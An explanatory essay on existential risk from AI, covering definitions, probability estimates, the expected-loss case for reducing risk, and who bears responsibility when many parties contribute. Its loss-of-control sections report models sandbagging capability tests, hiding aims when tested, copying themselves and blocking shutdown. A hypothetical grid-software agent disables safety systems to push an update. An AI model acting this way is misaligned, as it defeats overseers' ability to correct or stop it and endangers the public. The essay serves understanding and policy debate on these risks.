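# Reducing existential risk from AI: who is responsible, and what stress testing can show

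## What is existential risk from AI, and how could it arise?

Existential risk from artificial intelligence (AI) is the risk that advanced AI causes human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's future prospects. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) traces the idea from the novelist Samuel Butler, who wrote in 1863 about machines dominating humanity, through the mathematicians Alan Turing and Irving J. Good to present-day computer scientists. Experts still disagree about how likely this is. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), which governments initiated at a 2023 summit, says that some experts consider human extinction plausible, while others expect that AI will never gain the necessary capabilities or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time.

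### Extinction, collapse and disempowerment

Many later writers start from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's definition of existential risk. In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, Bostrom (2013) calls a risk existential if it threatens to end Earth-originating intelligent life early, or to permanently and drastically destroy its potential for desirable development. He grades disasters by scope (how many people and generations they affect) and severity (how badly). An existential catastrophe is at the top of both scales because it kills people or permanently ruins their quality of life, and does so for all or almost all future generations.

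Toby Ord, another philosopher, defines an existential catastrophe more briefly as "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential". "Humanity" here does not exclude other animals or whatever may succeed *Homo sapiens*, as Convergence Analysis' *Are existential risks just about humanity?* discusses. In *The precipice* (2020), Ord divides such catastrophes into extinction, unrecoverable collapse and unrecoverable dystopia.

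*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) adapts this division to AI. Extinction leaves no living humans. In an unrecoverable collapse, people survive but permanently lose the capacity to rebuild a viable civilisation. In permanent disempowerment, people may be numerous and even prosperous, but they have lost all meaningful influence over civilisation's direction and every realistic means of regaining it. Ord's "dystopia" is broader than permanent disempowerment because it would also include a permanent tyranny run by humans. Each outcome needs its own argument. Evidence that AI could wreck the world economy does not show that it could end civilisation, and civilisation could end without everyone dying.

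Suppose someone uses an AI model to help make a pathogen, and the outbreak kills a million people. That would be one of the worst disasters of the century, killing about one person in eight thousand. The other eight billion would still have farms, hospitals, universities and governments, and could rebuild and pass laws to prevent another outbreak. The disaster would be catastrophic, meaning very large but open to recovery, rather than existential. Bostrom observes that even the Spanish flu and the two world wars scarcely show on a graph of world population. The outbreak would be part of an existential catastrophe only if it led to something humanity could never recover from, such as a war that left no society able to rebuild. Usage varies, and *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) puts the threshold for catastrophe at around several million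 deaths and counts existential risks as a subset of catastrophic ones.

AI could lead to an existential catastrophe in at least three ways: misaligned systems could escape human control, people could use AI to cause mass harm, or humans could gradually lose influence.

### Misaligned systems that escape control

A system is misaligned when it pursues aims that its makers or users did not intend. This can happen without anyone's ill will, because developers train a model on data and feedback instead of writing out its behaviour rule by rule, and they cannot fully predict what it will do. Bengio and colleagues describe two ways training can go wrong. First, developers may reward a goal that is a poor substitute for the one they have in mind. In one experiment, feedback on answers made AI systems more likely to convince human evaluators that their answers were correct, without improving their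 accuracy. Second, a system may learn the wrong lesson from its examples. Researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that was always in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot.

Errors of this sort become more dangerous once a system can plan, because many different aims call for the same intermediate steps. Whatever its aim, a system will usually do better if it keeps running, holds more resources and avoids interference. Philosophers call this instrumental convergence. In Bostrom's illustration, a superintelligent machine with the task of making as many paperclips as possible removes humans because they might switch it off and because their bodies contain usable atoms. However, Sienicki and Sienicki point out that the mathematical results on power-seeking concern optimal strategies in particular models, and do not establish that trained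 systems will follow such strategies.

Developers can retrain or shelve a misaligned system if it behaves badly in tests, but it may be deployed to customers if it can distinguish tests from real use and behaves well only in tests. In some laboratory experiments, models showed part of this behavior by scoring lower than usual on capability tests when researchers told them that high scores would trigger restrictions. After deployment, competition pushes companies to give a useful system wider permissions and less supervision. If its aims conflict with those of its operators, it could conceal its actions, copy itself to computers they do not control, and block attempts to shut it down. Loss of control means that people can no longer correct, limit or shut down the system.

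Loss of control over AI comes in degrees. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, distinguish three. "Deviation" causes some harm and is fairly easy to contain. "Bounded" loss of control does great damage and is hard but possible to contain. "Strict" loss of control is permanent and as severe as possible, and is the only one of the three that is existential.

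Researchers also dispute whether an escaped system could kill everyone. *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, a Scientific American article by Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the US research institute RAND, describes how a team of three tried to show that AI is not conclusively an extinction threat in any scenario, but could not quite do so. They judged that detonating all of the world's roughly 12,000 nuclear warheads would probably leave survivors, but that a combination of engineered pathogens, or secret mass production of extremely powerful greenhouse gases, might kill everyone. To succeed, an AI would need to have extinction as an objective, control the relevant physical systems, persuade people to help and keep quiet, and be able to keep operating after society had collapsed.

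Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* replies that an AI in control could have billions of years to carry out its plan. But if people permanently lose control of their future, that is already an existential catastrophe, even if no one has died. Vermeer's team did not include this outcome because it counted only full extinction.

The experimental evidence for this route is suggestive but thin. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 19 studies of eight relevant properties, including strategic deception and self-preservation. It rated loss of control "weakly plausible", which describes the quality and direction of the evidence and is not an estimate of probability. Six of the eight properties received the same rating. Two studies of autonomous replication pointed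 in opposite directions. The evidence leaned against situational awareness (a model's knowledge of itself and its circumstances), partly because the positive studies could not separate self-knowledge from memorised text. Bengio and colleagues report that models now regularly recognise when they are being tested, which is a narrower ability. None of the 19 studies scored high on whether its results would hold outside the laboratory. The review covers models only up to mid-2025, and later ones may behave differently.

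### What such a system would need

Sienicki and Sienicki list the conditions under which an AI system could cause harm on this scale by its own actions. Four of them describe the system and its set-up, and someone could intervene on each of these four.

| Condition | What it means | Where someone could intervene |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | The skills that the harm would require, such as planning, hacking or deception | Test for dangerous skills before release, and hold back models that have them |
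| Autonomy | Choosing and carrying out steps without human approval | Require a person's consent for consequential steps |
| Access | Channels to the outside world: the internet, software tools, bank accounts, people who act on its advice | Withhold every tool and permission that the task does not need |
| Persistence | Continuing over time, through memory, scheduled runs or copies | Limit running time, guard the model's files against copying, keep the means to cut off computing power |

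They add strategic competence, the ability to adapt when people push back, and weak safeguards around the system. The list suggests where barriers could go, but a serious failure need not involve every item on it, because one brief action through a powerful connection could have lasting effects. The barriers are also imperfect. A system that can only produce text still has a kind of access if people follow its recommendations, and Stix and colleagues warn that future systems might manipulate users into granting further permissions. Even so, the same model poses a very different risk on an isolated test computer than in the control room of a power grid.

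In February 2026 Bengio and colleagues judged that AI agents, systems that carry out multi-step tasks with software tools, could not work alone for as long as a loss of control would require. By December 2026 the leading models were closer to that level of autonomy. They often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and they write most of the code at the companies that build them. In tests earlier in the year, some of them broke into real companies' systems. However, working for a day on an assigned task still falls far short of staying in operation while people try to stop them.

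### People who use AI for mass harm

Misuse does not require misalignment, because the model does what its user asks. Chin breaks the path into a hazard, an event and a consequence. The hazard is a model with knowledge relevant to chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Most people use such a model as an ordinary scientific tool, since the same biology serves medical research. But when a person or group that intends mass harm gains access to it, the model supplies expertise they lack. The event occurs when they build a weapon and release it. The consequence is injury and death on a scale that depends on how fast others detect the release and respond.

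Companies already treat the early part of this chain as a real possibility. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies released new models in 2025 with additional safeguards because their tests could not rule out that the models could meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons.

Misuse could cause a catastrophe much more easily than extinction. Vermeer calculates that a pathogen that killed 99.99 per cent of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and a few thousand could eventually revive the species. Some communities would isolate themselves as soon as they understood the danger. Misuse could still become existential if an attack destroyed the survivors' ability to rebuild, or if the user aimed to free an AI system from human control, in which case misuse and loss of control would be the same route.

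### Gradual loss of human influence

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) describes a route to existential catastrophe that could occur even if no AI system plots against its operators and no person means harm. It argues that economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well today partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because these institutions cannot run without human work. In the United States, about 60 per cent of national income goes to labour, and consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of the economy.

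If AI did most jobs better and more cheaply than people, firms that kept people in charge would lose business to firms that did not. Wages would fall, and ordinary buyers would have less influence over what is produced. A state funded by taxes on AI profits would have less reason to represent its citizens than one funded by taxes on their earnings. Companies would spend some of their new wealth on influencing law and public opinion, which would make it easier to replace more people. In the milder version, people would stay comfortable while the economy turned towards ends that have nothing to do with them. In the harsher version, AI systems would outbid people for land, energy and raw materials until people struggled to meet their basic needs.

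Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that accounts like this show a society sliding towards disaster without meaningful opposition. Every feedback loop in them speeds the process up, whereas people have historically fought over new technologies and changed their course. Kulveit and colleagues anticipate being asked why nobody would stop the process, and answer that losses of human influence in the economy, culture and the state reinforce one another. Strikes and boycotts work while employers and sellers need people, so resistance has far better prospects early than late. People can also delegate a great deal to AI without being disempowered, if they can still take the decisions back.

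### Decisive and accumulative risk

Kasirzadeh distinguishes paths to catastrophe by how they could unfold over time. The *decisive* hypothesis is that an abrupt, large-scale event would cause extinction or an irreversible decline; the paperclip machine is the standard example. The *accumulative* hypothesis is that many less severe disruptions would weaken society's resilience over a long period, until a shock triggered an irreversible collapse.

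Kasirzadeh illustrates accumulation with a scenario set in 2035. Convincing fake videos have made it nearly impossible to tell fact from fabrication, automated trading unsettles markets, and constant surveillance has led people to censor themselves. A cyberattack then cuts power on three continents, where societies have already lost much of their capacity to cope. None of the earlier harms was existential alone. If harms can accumulate in this way, work against fraud, surveillance and disinformation also reduces existential risk, although researchers have usually treated the two subjects as separate. The argument is weakest on whether the collapse would be permanent. Bostrom notes that one might expect people to rebuild eventually even after a complete collapse, so anyone who predicts a permanent one has to explain why they would not.

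The distinction only partly matches the three routes. Escape from control is usually described as a decisive event, while misuse could be one attack or a long series. The gradual loss of influence resembles accumulation but needs no final shock, and it could end with the economy still growing.

### Who could act

Five groups hold most of the means to intervene. *Developers* train AI models. They decide which capabilities to build, how to test them and when to release them. A few developers make frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. *Deployers* use models in their own products or work, so they largely decide what a model can access and how much it can do on its own. For example, a bank may connect a model to its payment system without the developer knowing. *Suppliers of computing power* make the chips or run the data centres that models train and operate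 on, and can refuse or cut off service. *Governments* can set rules for all of these groups, buy AI systems themselves and negotiate with other states. *The public* can act through its votes, purchases, work and protests. Of the five groups, it has the most to lose from delay on the gradual route, because that route weakens its ability to object.

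## How likely is it, and is the case for reducing it strong?

There are no past cases from which to calculate the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI, so researchers ask people for their judgement. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists estimates by well-known figures, from below 0.01 per cent for Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, to 99.9 per cent for Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who works on AI safety.

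### Who gave which estimate

The Forecasting Research Institute organised the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament in 2022 to try to narrow this range. It brought together experts on AI and other dangers with "superforecasters", people with a record of very good predictions. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*, the plan was to put them in teams, offer prizes for accuracy and let them talk until they converged, but they did not converge. The median AI expert gave a 3 per cent chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, about eight times the median superforecaster's figure.

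The Forecasting Research Institute now runs a standing panel of experts. Its *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports that in May and June 2026 it asked them about an outcome less extreme than extinction, in which AI causes the deaths of more than a tenth of humanity within five years. The experts answered for a "slow" scenario, in which AI in 2030 is still only a capable assistant, and a "rapid" one, in which it can match or surpass the best humans at mental and physical tasks. Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) reports on another recent panel, in which 272 experts also considered disasters that could kill millions rather than extinction.

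In September Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the AI company Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than 10 per cent. Tom's Hardware's *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'* connects his statement with the resignation of a colleague, Jacob Coxon, who accused Anthropic and OpenAI of gambling with people's lives. *Anthropic Researcher Says There’s 10% Chance of AI Killing ‘All Humans’* (Maxwell, 2026) reports that Hubinger considered current risks low and was describing a future without proper safeguards.

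In November, Paul Christiano told an audience in Toronto that there is "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years". Christiano helped invent the method of training models on human feedback and had just joined OpenAI's board. *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) quotes his definition of a takeover, in which AI systems pursue their own goals and anyone who wanted to stop them would be as powerless as a private citizen trying to stop the US military. He thought it reasonably likely that many people would die, but his definition does not require that. He also gave a figure for the coming year in an interview with Patel (*Paul Christiano*, 2026).

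| Who answered, and when | Outcome | Time span | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tournament superforecasters, 2022 | AI causes extinction (fewer than 5,000 people left) | By 2100 | Median 0.38% |
| Tournament AI experts, 2022 | The same | By 2100 | Median 3% |
| 1,321 AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction, or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | None stated | Median 5%, mean 16.2% |
| Expert panel, May–June 2026 | AI causes the deaths of over 10% of people within five years | By 2100 | Median 2% if progress is slow, 10% if rapid |
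| Evan Hubinger, September 2026 | AI kills all humans | Ten years | More than 10% |
| Paul Christiano, November 2026 | AI takeover | One year | Nearer 10% than 1% |
| Paul Christiano, November 2026 | AI takeover | Three years | "High"; about a coin flip if development goes as fast as possible |

### Why the numbers differ so much

Most rows of the table are answers to different questions. A takeover could leave most people alive, whereas Hubinger's estimate was for everyone dying. The time spans also differ. If the risk were the same every year, the tournament experts' 3 per cent by 2100 would come to about 0.04 per cent a year, and Hubinger's figure to just over 1 per cent a year. Christiano's estimate was 10 per cent for the next year alone. But the tournament experts expected most of the danger to come late, and put the chance of extinction by 2030 at only 0.02 per cent. Some estimates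 also depend on what people do in the meantime, such as whether companies slow down.

People disagree widely even when they answer the same question. Kauk (2026) reports in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* that the middle 90 per cent of AI researchers in the 2023 survey gave answers from 0 to 70 per cent. A minority with very high answers pulled the mean up to 16 per cent, more than three times the median of 5 per cent, and either figure could accurately be reported as the average. Answers also vary with who is asked. The audience at a Harvard event on the subject answered nearly the same question with a mean of 50.5 per cent, and *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) gives self-selection as one likely reason.

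Small probabilities are also hard to express. In a 2023 survey by the Forecasting Research Institute, the median respondent put the chance of human extinction by 2100 at 5 per cent when asked for a percentage. When the question asked for odds of "1 in X", the median answer was roughly one in 15 million, about 750,000 times lower. Few people can have firm beliefs about this probability if their answers depend so much on how the question is asked.

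Disagreement about how AI will develop underlies all this. In a later project, researchers asked a group worried about AI and a group of sceptics which future findings would change their minds. The worried group mostly picked questions about whether developers can prevent misalignment. The sceptics picked questions about lethal technologies and demonstrations of harmful power-seeking by AI. An answer that changed one group's views would often not change the other's.

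AI models agree with each other far more closely than people do. Kauk asked 241 language models the 2023 survey question, and their median answer was 10 per cent, with the middle 90 per cent of models between 3.5 and 15.8 per cent. These answers add little evidence about the risk, because models learn from text that includes the published surveys, and 18 per cent of their explanations referred to polls, experts or forecasters. Kauk warns that people who ask a chatbot may get the impression of a consensus that does not exist among humans.

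### How little anyone can check

The tournament included short-range questions to test the forecasters' accuracy, which is the usual reason to trust a forecaster. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares the forecasts with the outcomes of the first 38 of 172 questions to be resolved. The experts and the superforecasters both underestimated AI progress. In July 2025 an AI system reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, an outcome to which the experts had given a probability of 8.6 per cent and the superforecasters 2.3 per cent. Across four such measures of AI progress, the experts gave an average probability of 24.6 per cent to what happened, and the superforecasters 9.7 per cent.

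That result gives little reason to prefer the experts' higher estimate of extinction, because the two groups were about equally accurate over all 38 questions, which also covered subjects such as energy and weapons. Participants' accuracy on the short-range questions also had almost no correlation with their views of the long-term risks. The results do weaken one reason for a low estimate, the expectation that AI will improve slowly, but they do not show what very capable systems would do.

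The extinction forecasts are almost impossible to score. If AI causes extinction, nobody will be left to compare the estimates. If humanity reaches 2100 safely, that would barely favour either an expert who put the risk at 3 per cent or a superforecaster who put it at 0.38 per cent, because they had given survival a 97 and a 99.62 per cent chance. Christiano's coin-flip estimate is easier to test, because three years without a takeover would count noticeably against it, but only if companies had developed AI as fast as they could.

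### The argument from expected loss

The case for reducing the risk does not depend on settling these disputes. It combines three claims: extinction would be a vast and irreversible loss, the chance of it is not negligible, and people can lower that chance without giving up too much.

Suppose the chance is 1 per cent. With eight billion people alive, the expected number of deaths is

0.01 × 8,000,000,000 = 80,000,000

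which is about the death toll of the Second World War. "Expected" means an average over what might happen: in 99 cases out of 100 nobody dies, and in one case everyone does. A measure that lowered the chance from 1 per cent to 0.9 per cent would save eight million lives in expectation. If it cost 100 billion dollars, that would be 12,500 dollars for each life.

*The size of the loss.* The sum counts only people now alive. Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, recalls Bostrom's conservative estimate that 10<sup>16</sup> people could still live on Earth. If they count as much as living people, a 1 per cent chance of extinction means an expected loss of 100 trillion lives. Philosophers dispute whether people who may never exist should count in this way. Häggström, a mathematician who takes the risk very seriously, has come to regard the argument as an impractical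 detour, since the danger to living people is reason enough. The sum leaves out permanent disempowerment, which might involve no deaths, so people have to judge separately how bad it would be. Irreversibility also matters for a practical reason, since nobody could learn from an extinction as investigators and airlines learn from an air crash.

*The size of the chance.* The argument holds even at lower estimates than Hubinger's or Christiano's. At the superforecasters' 0.38 per cent, the expected death toll is still about 30 million. At 0.01 per cent, LeCun's upper limit, it is 800,000. To bring it below a thousand, a sceptic would have to be confident that the chance is less than one in eight million. It is hard to see what evidence could support such confidence about a technology that has repeatedly surprised forecasters.

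The claim that people can lower the risk has the least support. The panel's median forecast for 2100 is five times higher with rapid progress than with slow progress, and Christiano told Patel that the risk for the next year would be well above 10 per cent if developers took no precautions that slowed them down. Both views imply that pace and care matter, but they are judgements about whole scenarios, and progress could turn out slow for technical reasons that no policy controls. They do not show that a particular law or safeguard would work, and some measures could make things worse, for example if only the most careful companies slowed down and others overtook them. A few more weeks of tests before a release would have small drawbacks, while a halt of many years would give up a great deal. The expected-loss argument is therefore a good reason to look for ways of reducing the risk and to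 adopt those that plausibly work and have small drawbacks, but it cannot justify a measure with large drawbacks without evidence about that measure.

### Objections and replies

Jake Gold, a software engineer, objects to putting numbers on the risk. Insurers can estimate the chance of a fire because they have records of many fires, but nobody has observed an extinction caused by AI. Gold (2026), in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, adds that no established field has a record of predicting one, so when someone with an impressive job title says "10 per cent", the public mistakes a personal hunch for an expert finding. He is right to doubt the precision of such numbers. However, people sometimes have to decide without a base rate, and the lack of one is no reason to treat the chance as zero or to skip the analysis. Before the first nuclear test in 1945, physicists considered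 whether the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. They had no earlier nuclear explosions to count, so they worked from theory and concluded that ignition was very unlikely, while noting that their argument was complex and lacked a satisfactory experimental basis.

Other critics distrust any argument that multiplies a tiny probability by an enormous loss. The seventeenth-century philosopher Blaise Pascal argued that even a small chance of infinite happiness is reason enough to believe in God, and by the same method almost any wild story could determine policy if its stakes were high enough. Häggström shares some of this unease. If a new model had one chance in a million of killing everyone, the expected toll would be 8,000 deaths, which he thinks deserves serious weight but does not by itself settle whether releasing the model would be wrong. With Bostrom's larger estimates of future population,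 which assume that people settle other galaxies, even a chance of one in 10<sup>30</sup> would yield trillions of expected deaths, and no one could justify crossing the street. The objection is a good one against arguments of that kind, but it has little force against a chance of 1 per cent, or even 0.38 per cent, because people routinely insure themselves against less likely dangers.

A third, political complaint, made by critics such as the AI researcher Timnit Gebru, is that talk of extinction draws attention away from harms AI already causes, such as biased decisions, misinformation and loss of privacy. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) sets this out as a formal argument with two premises. The first is that discussing existential risk increases hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate policy debates while they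 call for self-regulation, and shifts the attention of companies and politicians to the future. The second is that anything with these effects distracts from present harms.

Swoboda and colleagues find no evidence for the link with investment. Funding for generative AI grew nearly eightfold from 2022, to 25.2 billion dollars, but they think the success of ChatGPT explains both the funding and the worry. More investment could also pay for work on present harms. Besides executives, many academics, politicians and members of civil society with no stake in the companies signed the best-known statement on extinction risk. Executives also don't always ask for self-regulation. ABC News' *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity* (2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called in September for the industry to slow down and outlined a plan that involved governments. Existential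 risk may still compete with present harms for legislators' time, and critics could try to measure this. But even proof that it distracts legislators would not settle whether the danger is real.

Many people also expect plenty of chances to intervene before AI could do anything irreversible. They think engineers would notice dangerous behaviour, small accidents would alarm the public, and governments would step in. Swoboda and colleagues call this the Checkpoints for Intervention Argument and count it among the three most popular arguments. Some experts on the 2026 panel likewise expected warning events to bring protective rules before a disaster could kill a tenth of humanity. There will probably be warnings of some kind, as the median expert gave a 62 per cent chance that by 2050 an AI-driven event will kill at least 50 people or do 100 billion dollars of damage.

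It is less clear whether people would act on the warnings in time. Christiano argues that companies' risk assessment is probably too immature to detect when things start to go wrong. Companies that did notice would find it hard to stop, partly because their security is too weak to prevent others from stealing a powerful system they had held back. Rapid progress would also leave less time between checkpoints. The argument is much more convincing for the gradual loss of human influence, which would take years and be visible, than for a system that hides its aims. In either case, it is a reason to prepare for the checkpoints, because they help only if someone has the authority and the means to use them.

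Finally, AI could speed up medicine, so delaying it could mean more deaths. The experts in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* thought that rapid progress could add ten years to life expectancy. A rough calculation shows how much a year's delay would have to reduce the risk of extinction to be worthwhile. About 60 million people die each year, or 0.75 per cent of the world's population. The case for haste is strongest if advanced AI would prevent all these deaths as soon as it arrived. A year's delay would then lead to as many expected deaths as a 0.75 per cent chance of extinction. Counting only people alive today, the delay would be worthwhile if it lowered the risk by more than 0.75 percentage points. If AI would prevent one million deaths a year, a reduction of 0.0125 points would be enough.

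Much of the disagreement over a pause depends on this comparison. Someone who puts the risk at 10 per cent can easily believe that a year of safety research would remove a tenth of it, or one percentage point. But if the risk is only 0.38 per cent, as the superforecasters estimate, the delay would not be justified even if it eliminated the risk entirely. Each further year of delay has to reduce the risk further to be justified, so the same reasoning may support a short pause but count against a permanent ban.

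### How much risk is tolerable, and who should agree to it

Häggström compares the head of an AI company who is about to release a more capable model with a taxi driver taking a family across a canal. The bridge starts to lift, and the driver offers to jump the gap, which would save five minutes but carry a 1 per cent risk of killing everyone in the car. Any sane passenger would refuse. The model could do far more good than saving five minutes, but the risk falls on eight billion people instead of a carload, nobody knows how large it is, and the company head, unlike the driver, hasn't asked the people at risk.

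No activity is free of risk, so there must be some level people would accept. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson calls the highest probability of extinction that a person would accept from AI development that person's "Faust parameter". He sets his own at 2 per cent, because advanced AI might save humanity from other dangers. Under this limit, development could continue if the superforecasters' estimate is right, but not if the tournament experts' 3 per cent is. Häggström says only that his own limit is far below the present risk, which he judges to be in double digits. He also thinks developers should have to show that the risk is small before they release a model, so that uncertainty counts against release.

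He warns against applying such a limit to one model at a time. If each release carried an independent 2 per cent chance of extinction, humanity would survive *n* releases with probability 0.98<sup>*n*</sup>, which falls below one half at the 35th release. Several companies each release several models a year, so they could all stay within the limit and still, together, make extinction more likely than not. The limit has to apply to the whole course of AI development, and somebody has to add up the risks from different companies.

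Consent is harder still. In medicine, a patient who understands the risks may accept or refuse a treatment. If everyone on Earth had the same right over AI, any one person could stop it, and the same rule would have stopped most large projects in history. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson, whom Häggström cites, says it is misleading to speak of informed consent if individuals cannot refuse. Häggström therefore proposes collective consent through elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters are well informed about it, but in August 2025 he saw no such elections.

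The people who build the technology do not clearly consent either. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) describes a survey in which more than half of the AI researchers wanted to slow or stop the development of frontier models. Even a well-informed election in the United States, where the leading companies are, would exclude the roughly 95 per cent of humanity who live elsewhere and would share the consequences.

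## Who is responsible for a danger that many people help create?

Several companies could each keep the risk from their own models within a tolerable limit and together still make a catastrophe likely. Who would be responsible for it depends on what "responsible" means. Someone responsible for a harm may have *caused* it, by doing something without which it would not have happened. They may also have been *able to prevent* it, had a *duty* to prevent it, or be *answerable* for it afterwards, by explaining, accepting blame or paying. In daily life, all four usually apply to the same person. A driver who runs a red light and injures a cyclist caused the injury, could have braked, had a duty to brake and will have to answer for it in court. When thousands of people contribute to a danger, the four can apply to different people.

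In *Moral Responsibility and the Problem of Many Hands* (reviewed in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews), the philosopher Ibo van de Poel and his co-authors distinguish forward-looking from backward-looking senses of "responsibility". The forward-looking senses are obligation and the virtue of taking on duties willingly and meeting them with judgement. The backward-looking senses are accountability, blameworthiness and liability for something that has already happened. With most dangers, the prospect of blame or a lawsuit gives people a reason to do their duty. Extinction removes that reason, since nobody would be left to blame or sue anyone.

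### One disaster and five excuses

Imagine a disaster that grows out of ordinary business decisions. A developer trains a frontier model that is very good at repairing software. Its testers notice that the model sometimes bypasses access controls that block its task. Managers judge the fault rare, mention it in the technical documentation and release the model. A cloud company supplies the computers that run the model. A software firm builds the model into an agent that installs updates for electricity companies. Customers have complained about delays, so the firm drops the step in which a person approves each update. Three hundred grid operators buy the agent and connect it to their control systems.

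One winter night, a safety system blocks the agent from installing an urgent update, so the agent disables the safety system at all 300 operators. The update contains an error. Much of a continent loses power for two months, and a million people die. The total harm, including a monetary value for the lives lost, is 10 trillion dollars.

| Party | What it did | What it could have done | Its excuse |
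|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Released a model with a known fault | Retrain the model or delay the release | The documentation mentioned the fault, and the software firm chose the use |
| Cloud company | Ran the model | Refuse or cut off service | It does not monitor what customers do with its computers |
| Software firm | Dropped human approval | Keep it | It did not train the model, and customers wanted speed |
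| Grid operators | Gave the agent access to safety systems | Restrict its permissions | They bought a finished product and cannot inspect a model |
| Government | Set no rules for AI in power grids | Require tests or human approval | The companies understood the technology better |

Each excuse is partly true. The government did little to cause the blackout, but it could have prevented it at all 300 operators with a single rule. The blackout could not have happened without what the cloud company supplied, but few people would say the company had a duty to check its customers' electrical engineering. The grid operators would probably have to answer to the public first, because the power failed on their grids, although they knew less about the model than anyone else in the chain except the cloud company.

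### The problem of many hands

The political theorist Dennis Thompson calls this the problem of many hands. Thompson (2017) explains in *Designing Responsibility* that so many people contribute to what large organisations do that it is hard, even in principle, to identify who is responsible for the results. Van de Poel and his co-authors define the problem more narrowly, as a situation in which it is reasonable to hold a group responsible for an outcome, but not any individual in it.

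Thompson rejects punishing only individuals, because courts would often punish people who could not have prevented the outcome. He also rejects punishing only the organisation, because that treats every member as equally guilty or equally innocent. He would take the search for responsible individuals much further than most investigations do, and he thinks many of the usual excuses fail. On the standard view, people are morally responsible for an outcome if their acts or omissions helped cause it and they did not act in ignorance or under compulsion.

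On Thompson's account, the software firm's managers could not excuse themselves by arguing that a competitor would have sold the same agent, because every firm could argue the same and nobody would be responsible for anything. He therefore counts an act as a cause if it would have been necessary for the outcome in the absence of other sufficient causes. Ignorance does not excuse executives who should have known that a kind of mistake was probable, even if they did not foresee the particular one. The developer's managers never imagined a blackout, but their own testers had told them that such mistakes were probable. Officials who say they had no choice usually mean that they disliked all the options. In Thompson's example, a regulator has to allow deep-water oil drilling but can still insist that the drillers spend more on safety.

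He also advises investigators to describe the outcome precisely. One or two people at the software firm decided to drop human approval, even though nobody there caused "the blackout" alone.

Thompson concedes that this approach has limits. After investigators have assigned all the blame they fairly can, the harm is still far larger than the sum of the individual faults. The manager who dropped the approval step made a common commercial mistake, and no fair penalty for it would be proportionate to a million deaths.

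### The responsibility gap

Machines that learn may make responsibility harder to assign. Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, starts from the principle that people are responsible only for what they control. The manufacturer of an ordinary machine specifies how it will behave, and an operator who follows the manual takes over control and responsibility. If the machine does not behave as specified, the manufacturer is responsible again. A learning machine, however, changes its own rules as it works. Matthias describes a lift that adapts to the traffic in an office tower and one day leaves an executive waiting half an hour, so that he misses an important meeting. The manufacturer could not have predicted this, and nobody in the building told the lift to do it. Matthias concludes that society must either give up such machines, which he considers unrealistic, or accept that no one is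 responsible for some of their actions.

The argument is sound for a particular action but weaker for a type of risk. The developer in the example could not have predicted that its model would disable safety systems on a particular winter night, but it knew that the model got round access controls. Matthias allows in a footnote that the lift's manufacturer might be responsible for selling it without a proper warning of its dangers. A real gap in responsibility would remain if a developer had searched thoroughly for faults and found none. *Diffused responsibility*, an article on AI systems that advise doctors, attributes such gaps to badly managed sharing of responsibility, which people can avoid by deciding beforehand who will answer for what.

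### What 272 experts thought

Experts largely agree on who should carry most of the responsibility. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) surveyed the 272 experts that Axios reported on, who came from 37 countries and from universities, companies, governments and civil society. It used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's answers and reasons, and may then revise their own. Of the 272, 214 completed all three rounds, which were held in September, October and November 2025. The survey covered 24 risks, from discrimination and fraud to misaligned AI. Experts rated only the risks they knew about, so the number of raters varied from 34 to 163.

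Saeri and colleagues defined responsibility as a combination of obligation (how much a party should lead efforts against the risk), capability (whether it has the skills and resources) and causal influence (how much it contributes to the harm). The experts rated seven kinds of party from 1, "not at all responsible", to 5, "primarily responsible".

Developers of general-purpose models and governance actors (governments, regulators and standards bodies) received median marks of 4 to 5 for nearly all the risks. People who are affected by AI but don't use it received 2 to 3 for most risks, and one expert explained that they "lack both the agency and systemic leverage to mitigate risk". Saeri and colleagues describe the marks for infrastructure providers, which supply computing power or data, as comparatively low, but elsewhere they write that experts assigned moderate to high responsibility for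 many risks to these providers, as well as to deployers and users.

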